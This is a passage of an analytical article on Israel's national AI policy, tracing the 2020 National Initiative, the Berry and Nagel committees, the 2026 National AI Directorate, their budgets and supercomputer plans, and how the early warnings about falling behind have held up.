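- **Equipment and software for data centres.** Nvidia already employs 5,000 people in Israel and plans to double that. More than 70 Israeli start-ups work on data-centre infrastructure such as energy, cooling and storage.
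- **Physical AI.** This means systems that sense and act in the real world, such as drones, robots and self-driving cars. The Authority counts 123 Israeli companies, including Mobileye, whose technology is in more than 230 million vehicles.
- **Alliances.** Israel was one of seven founding signatories of Pax Silica in December 2025, and the Authority hopes membership will secure chips and models.

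This is recognisably Ben-Israel's approach. Both plans concentrate on a few fields, rely on skilled people, and call for state funding of things the market won't provide early enough. The top-five target remains, though it now applies to AI applications and venture capital. The main change is that the Authority openly says which race Israel should stay out of.

The slogan that a small country should compete where excellence matters more than scale is a little too convenient, because it is hard to know where that is. Some of the Authority's own evidence is also awkward for this argument. To show that Physical AI is still open to newcomers, the Authority points to two new companies founded by the well-known researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Each has raised more than $1 billion, about a third of what Ben-Israel wanted for all of Israel over five years.

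The case for applications has a similar weakness. The Authority argues that models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so the profits will move to whoever builds products on top of them. It cites a narrowing gap between the best models and a 280-fold fall, between late 2022 and late 2024, in the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability. But the Authority also warns that AI agents can already do much of what Israeli business software does, at almost no extra cost. If so, better models might also replace some of the companies that build AI applications.

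Physical AI looks safer, because somebody still has to make the sensors and get them to work in dust and heat. The Authority calls it an asymmetric bet that succeeds whether or not general intelligence arrives soon. That is plausible for the hardware but less certain for the software that connects the parts. The Authority thinks Israel is strongest in this software, but a sufficiently capable AI might learn to write it.

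All of this also depends on access to foreign models. An Israeli company that builds on an American model is in trouble if the American company stops selling to it, and a local supercomputer helps only if Israel has a good model it can run there. Models with open weights are the obvious backup, but some of the strongest are Chinese, and relying on them wouldn't help Israel regain Washington's trust.

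## His warnings about falling behind, and what happened

In the 2020 report, Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman warned that Israel would pay for doing nothing. Their warnings come down to four claims:

- The Israeli AI industry may perish if it doesn't reach a critical mass, meaning enough people, equipment and research to sustain itself.
- Talented people will leave.
- Israel will lose its edge in military technology.
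- Without a central administration, the government may waste the money it does spend.

Two of these are hard to disprove because they are worded with "may". But the government never carried out the plan, so six years later one can at least ask whether things went as the three expected.

By 2022 Ben-Israel sounded less alarmed. In Ynetnews' *Israel’s AI sector falling behind due to political instability, experts*, he said that Naftali Bennett's government had prepared a budget and that the finance minister, Avigdor Liberman, was ready to put NIS 1 billion into AI, but then the government "[fell] as it always does here in Israel." He now talked about what Israel had to do to "stay a major player", which implies that he thought it still was one. Meir Feder, head of Tel Aviv University's AI centre, was gloomier, calling Israel "far, far behind" the governments that were investing.

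The government eventually approved roughly a billion shekels for AI, but for a plan that wasn't Ben-Israel's. The State Comptroller of Israel (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness*, reports that it approved about NIS 550 million in August 2021, under Bennett, and up to NIS 500 million more in February 2023, under Netanyahu.

### A report that ministers never discussed

The Comptroller, who audits the government, also traced what happened to the 2020 report. Netanyahu received a draft in May 2019, and the head of the National Security Council received the final draft that December. The government changed several times, and the report came out only in September 2020. The council was supposed to take the recommendations to the government but didn't. No authorised government forum discussed them, and nobody budgeted for them.

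The usual explanation is that Israel held five elections in four years, but the Comptroller also blames administrative delays unrelated to the National Initiative's own work. Under the same prime minister, the cyber plan had become a government resolution in about three months. The obvious difference is that Netanyahu had no stable majority in 2019. This is a problem for the argument that a small country can organise itself quickly, because personal connections in government don't help much when the government changes often.

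### One billion out of five

A second committee was already at work before the report came out. In February 2020, TELEM, a voluntary forum of public bodies that pool money for research infrastructure, had asked Orna Berry to review what the state should do about AI. Berry is a former government chief scientist and Google executive. In December 2020 her committee recommended spending NIS 5 billion, half of what Ben-Israel and his co-authors had proposed three months earlier.

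The government approved about a fifth of that, in two phases, and then struggled to spend it. By the end of 2023, officials had signed agreements for only NIS 220 million of the first NIS 550 million. The Comptroller gives figures for the main parts:

- **Supercomputing:** about NIS 30 million of NIS 270 million.
- **People:** about NIS 34 million of NIS 62 million. The universities' budget committee awarded about 50 scholarships, when Berry's committee had recommended roughly 1,000.
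- **Hebrew and Arabic language technology:** NIS 138 million of NIS 180 million. This includes a NIS 37 million agreement for a language model that the Defence Ministry's research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase.

The second phase started even more slowly. The government approved the money in February 2023, but TELEM's members didn't sign the agreement for it until September 2024. Neither phase covered data literacy, which Ben-Israel had wanted for everyone, and the Education Ministry wasn't a partner in either.

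These figures count against the idea that Israel's main problem was a lack of money. The officials in charge had NIS 550 million and couldn't commit even half of it in time. A budget of NIS 10 billion would have had to go through many of the same agencies and tenders. Ben-Israel could fairly answer that this is why he wanted a central administration. The Comptroller points out that TELEM had no authority over budgets and that no single body was responsible for the national programme.

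The Comptroller's staff presented these findings to a Knesset committee on 9 December 2024. The record of the hearing, *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024), lists Liberman as a participant but not Ben-Israel. Liberman disagreed with Ben-Israel about where to put a central body. He accused the Prime Minister's Office of an "imperialist" habit of absorbing everything, including cyber and AI. He said it had no attention to spare for these subjects, and that concentrating them there only slowed things down. As finance minister, he had backed a plan to put the Science Ministry in charge.

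The Comptroller, too, preferred the Science Ministry. But that ministry had published a national AI programme in January 2023, just as a new government took office, and then did not carry it out. This makes the argument for the Prime Minister's Office easy to understand, even if Liberman was right that prime ministers are busy.

### The Nagel Committee

Netanyahu chose his own office. In mid-2025 he appointed a committee under Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general and professor. That August the committee proposed spending NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for a state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 processors, NIS 2 billion for developing researchers and bringing Israeli experts home, and NIS 1 billion for training in high schools and the army. It again wanted Israel in the world's top five, and it called AI leadership "an existential necessity".

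Sobelman and Genkin, in INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, accused the committee of "rushing toward the AI abyss". They think it confused status symbols with results. A government can improve its international ranking by publishing a policy it never carries out, while something that helps citizens, such as completing a flagship public project, may not affect the ranking. They aren't persuaded that coming fourth or fifth in the world would do much for the economy, public services or security.

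They make a similar objection to the supercomputer. Most of what the committee wanted from AI, such as better public services, requires running models that already exist, which takes much less computing power than training new ones. Private companies have built nearly all the largest models, and even China works through commercial firms. Sobelman and Genkin compare computing power to electricity: a country needs a certain total supply, but no sensible government would put all its money into one giant power station. They would rather have:

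- a computing centre that the universities run themselves, with state vouchers to cover any remaining shortage
- a modest government centre for sensitive data about citizens
- data centres in Israel that American technology companies build with local partners

This argument is convincing about who should own the machines, but less convincing as a criticism of the proposal's size, because earlier in 2025 the same two authors had recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors.

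They also show how much waiting costs. A sub-team of the National Initiative had proposed a supercomputer that would rank around 20th in the world, at about NIS 1 billion to build and run from 2021 to 2025. Berry's committee put the cost of a similar machine at NIS 2.2 billion. Nagel's would cost NIS 18 billion and rank around 20th among AI supercomputers in 2027. Nearly all the growth in these plans comes from the price of computing. Without the computers, Nagel asked for NIS 7 billion, less than the roughly NIS 9 billion left in the 2020 plan after subtracting the machine, if the plan's total included it.

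A cheap machine from 2021 wouldn't have kept its ranking, so the case for having acted in 2020 is weaker than it looks. The sub-team planned to upgrade only a fifth of the machine's components each year, while the cost of the hardware used to train leading models was doubling about every nine months. Sobelman and Genkin doubt that even Nagel's NIS 18 billion would hold 20th place beyond 2028. By waiting, Israel mostly lost a few years of use by its researchers, who had very little computing power in the meantime.

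Nagel argued his own case in The Jerusalem Post's *Preparing Israel for a revolution in AI leadership*, in September 2026. He says the committee's central recommendation was a strong national body, because AI affects nearly every ministry and somebody has to set priorities and prevent duplication. He also stresses people over machines, because a country can buy computers but can't produce a generation of researchers overnight. He adds that doctors, teachers and lawyers will need to understand AI too. Ben-Israel had been saying much the same since 2018.

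It's a good argument, but it doesn't match the budget, in which the committee gave the supercomputer six times as much as researchers and training combined. Nagel could reply that computers cost more, and that good researchers leave if they have nothing to work with. Still, if people are the scarce resource, it is strange to spend 72% of the money on something that goes out of date in a few years.

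### The Directorate and the 2026 election

Nagel quickly got his national body, the new National AI Directorate. In October 2025 Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who had commanded the army's visual intelligence unit, to head it. According to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026), the government approved a national programme on 16 June 2026 with a goal of 100,000 processors. Netanyahu promised to make Israel an AI superpower "just as we did with cyber".

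The plan that Askal presented in August was much smaller. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* lists 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders, a tender for a quantum computer with no stated budget, and an effort to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed so far. At current prices, 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost $13.5 billion, far more than Nagel's entire budget. Officials were reportedly ready to settle for 3,000–6,000 more processors for government and universities, and to encourage private companies to buy the rest.

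| Plan | Proposed total | Supercomputer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Initiative, September 2020 | NIS 10 billion over five years | About NIS 1 billion | Ministers never discussed it |
| Berry, December 2020 | NIS 5 billion | About NIS 2.2 billion | About NIS 1 billion approved in two phases |
| Nagel, August 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | About NIS 18 billion | The government set up the Directorate |
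| Directorate, August 2026 | No itemised budget | Up to 100,000 processors, at an undisclosed cost | NIS 3 billion budget for 2026 |

On paper, NIS 3 billion in one year is more than the NIS 2 billion a year that Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman had wanted, but the Directorate has not said how it will divide the money. It had expected its budget to reach NIS 3.6 billion, until the Finance Ministry told it that the increase would be only NIS 1 billion.

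The government also plans to put the new supercomputer in a foreign country, although Globes found officials still arguing about it. Supporters say data centres can be built much faster abroad. They have a point, because Israel's electricity regulator had just suspended approvals of new data-centre connections for four months while it reconsidered its policy. A site outside the range of Iranian missiles would also be safer.

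Ben-Israel and his co-authors had warned against relying on computers abroad, and a foreign host could switch off the national supercomputer or block Israeli users. The plan to put it abroad is also hard to reconcile with Askal's own warnings. He said in November that countries could lose much of their sovereignty within five to seven years if foreign companies run the AI in their electricity, water and health systems (*Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, The Jerusalem Post). i24NEWS reported that his targets include 2 gigawatts of power for AI and a "sovereign" Israeli model.

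By then the government that had created the Directorate was close to losing power. Netanyahu's coalition lost ground in the October 2026 election, and President Isaac Herzog asked Gadi Eisenkot to form a government after 67 of the Knesset's 120 members recommended him, as Baruch (2026) reported in *It's official*. Eisenkot told Herzog on 6 December that he had succeeded, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't* (2026), but he still had to win a vote of confidence.

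Money will be tight. Before the election, the government took 4.9% from every ministry's budget to pay for weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli gov't approves NIS 2.5 billion for defense, slashing ministry budgets*. The Knesset's Finance Committee did move about NIS 67 million to the AI headquarters that month from elsewhere in the Prime Minister's Office, according to The Yeshiva World's *BUDGET RESHUFFLE* (2026). In November, Finance Ministry officials were preparing an austerity budget for 2027 and 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Finance Ministry austerity plan revealed*. A new prime minister who needs savings could easily cut an office so closely tied to Netanyahu, and Israel would then have dropped another AI plan because of an election.

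### Did Israel fall behind?

The usual evidence that Israel fell behind is the Global AI Index, in which the British news company Tortoise Media scores countries on investment, innovation and use of AI. The Comptroller says Israel fell from 5th out of 62 countries in 2019 to 9th out of 83 in 2024. But the 2020 report puts Israel 12th in December 2019.

The two figures almost certainly come from different editions. Tortoise's first index, in December 2019, covered 54 countries, so the ranking of 5th out of 62 must come from a later one. The Comptroller's staff told the Knesset that Israel went from 5th to 7th to 9th, which fits a fall that began after 2019. In that case, Israel first climbed from 12th to 5th, reaching the National Initiative's target of the top five while the initiative's report remained shelved.

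The rankings don't show that ignoring the report helped. Tortoise doesn't adjust for population or the size of the economy, and Sobelman and Genkin expect Israel to keep slipping on its index unless the country spends far more than is proportionate to its size. Other rankings are no more reliable. The Comptroller cites Israel's fall from 20th to 30th between 2020 and 2023 in an index of government readiness by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Israel rose sharply in 2024, but Sobelman and Genkin found that this was because Oxford Insights had mistakenly counted a paper by two Israeli ministries as official national policy.

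Tortoise's results by category are more useful than its overall ranking. In 2024 Israel did very well in talent and research but came 26th in infrastructure, 32nd in government strategy and 65th in operating environment. This fits Ben-Israel's complaint that the state was the weak partner.

Israel's failure to carry out a national plan doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Israeli AI companies raised $7.9 billion in 2025, up from almost $5 billion the year before, according to JNS's *‘Israel needs to remain in the forefront of the AI race’* (2025). The 2018 figure was $2.25 billion, though the two counts may define an AI company differently. Dror Bin, who heads the Israel Innovation Authority, warned that a good position today doesn't guarantee one in the future. The totals are also weak evidence about whether the plan mattered, because AI investment rose worldwide. A better test would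 compare the change in Israel's share of that investment with the change in the share of a similar country that did carry out a national plan.

The fall in the ranking has the same problem. Israel may have slipped because its government did too little, or because bigger countries started to take AI seriously and would have passed it anyway. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't use its results to tell which explanation is right.

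### How the four warnings have held up

The industry has survived, but the companies that tried to build their own large models have done badly. Globes reported that start-ups such as AI21 had suffered setbacks, closed or been sold, and that Decart, the latest Israeli hope, was about to become part of Anthropic. These companies needed scale more than most, so the idea of critical mass seems to apply to them. The plan probably wouldn't have saved them, because its budget was far too small for them to compete with the American laboratories.

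The evidence for the warning about talent is better. Nagel says some experts left because Israeli universities lacked the infrastructure they needed, and the Innovation Authority estimates a shortage of 1,500 AI experts. Tzally Greenberg, in The Jerusalem Post's *The first economic test of the emerging Gadi Eisenkot government*, reports that the number of research and development workers in Israel fell by 3,500, the first drop in a decade. The share of private technology companies' employees who work in Israel fell from 69% to 62%. Greenberg was arguing against budget cuts. These figures also cover all of high tech, so the war is at least as likely a cause as the missing AI plan. By a count that JNS cites, Israel still has the world's highest concentration of AI talent, at about 1.13% of its workforce.

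Very little public evidence exists on Israel's military edge. The Comptroller notes that the army used AI widely in the war that began in October 2023, including to locate hostages. That fits Ben-Israel's 2022 remark that the army wasn't waiting for the government. Liberman worries about the long run. He told the Knesset that Israel trains about 8,000 engineers a year and Iran about 240,000, a tenth of them very good. If he's right, Iran trains three very good engineers for every engineer of any kind in Israel. But these figures cover all branches of engineering, and Iran has much less access to advanced chips. None of this suggests that Israel has already lost its edge, and the army always needed a civilian plan less than any other part of the country did.

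The warning about waste was half right. With no central administration, the government mostly failed to spend its money, which is a different problem. Some waste there probably was: Globes reports that officials dropped a Hebrew language model after ChatGPT appeared, having already put millions of shekels into it. (A Defence Ministry official told the Knesset in 2024 that his directorate had released a Hebrew model that April, so not all of the work stopped.)

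Duplication has got worse in at least one field since Israel set up a central body. The Innovation Authority already had a quantum programme worth NIS 1.1 billion and had asked for proposals to build an Israeli quantum computer by 2029. The Directorate then issued its own tender. People in the industry told Globes that suppliers no longer knew which agency was in charge. The Directorate is only a year old and may sort this out, but it would need the power to overrule agencies with more money and experience.
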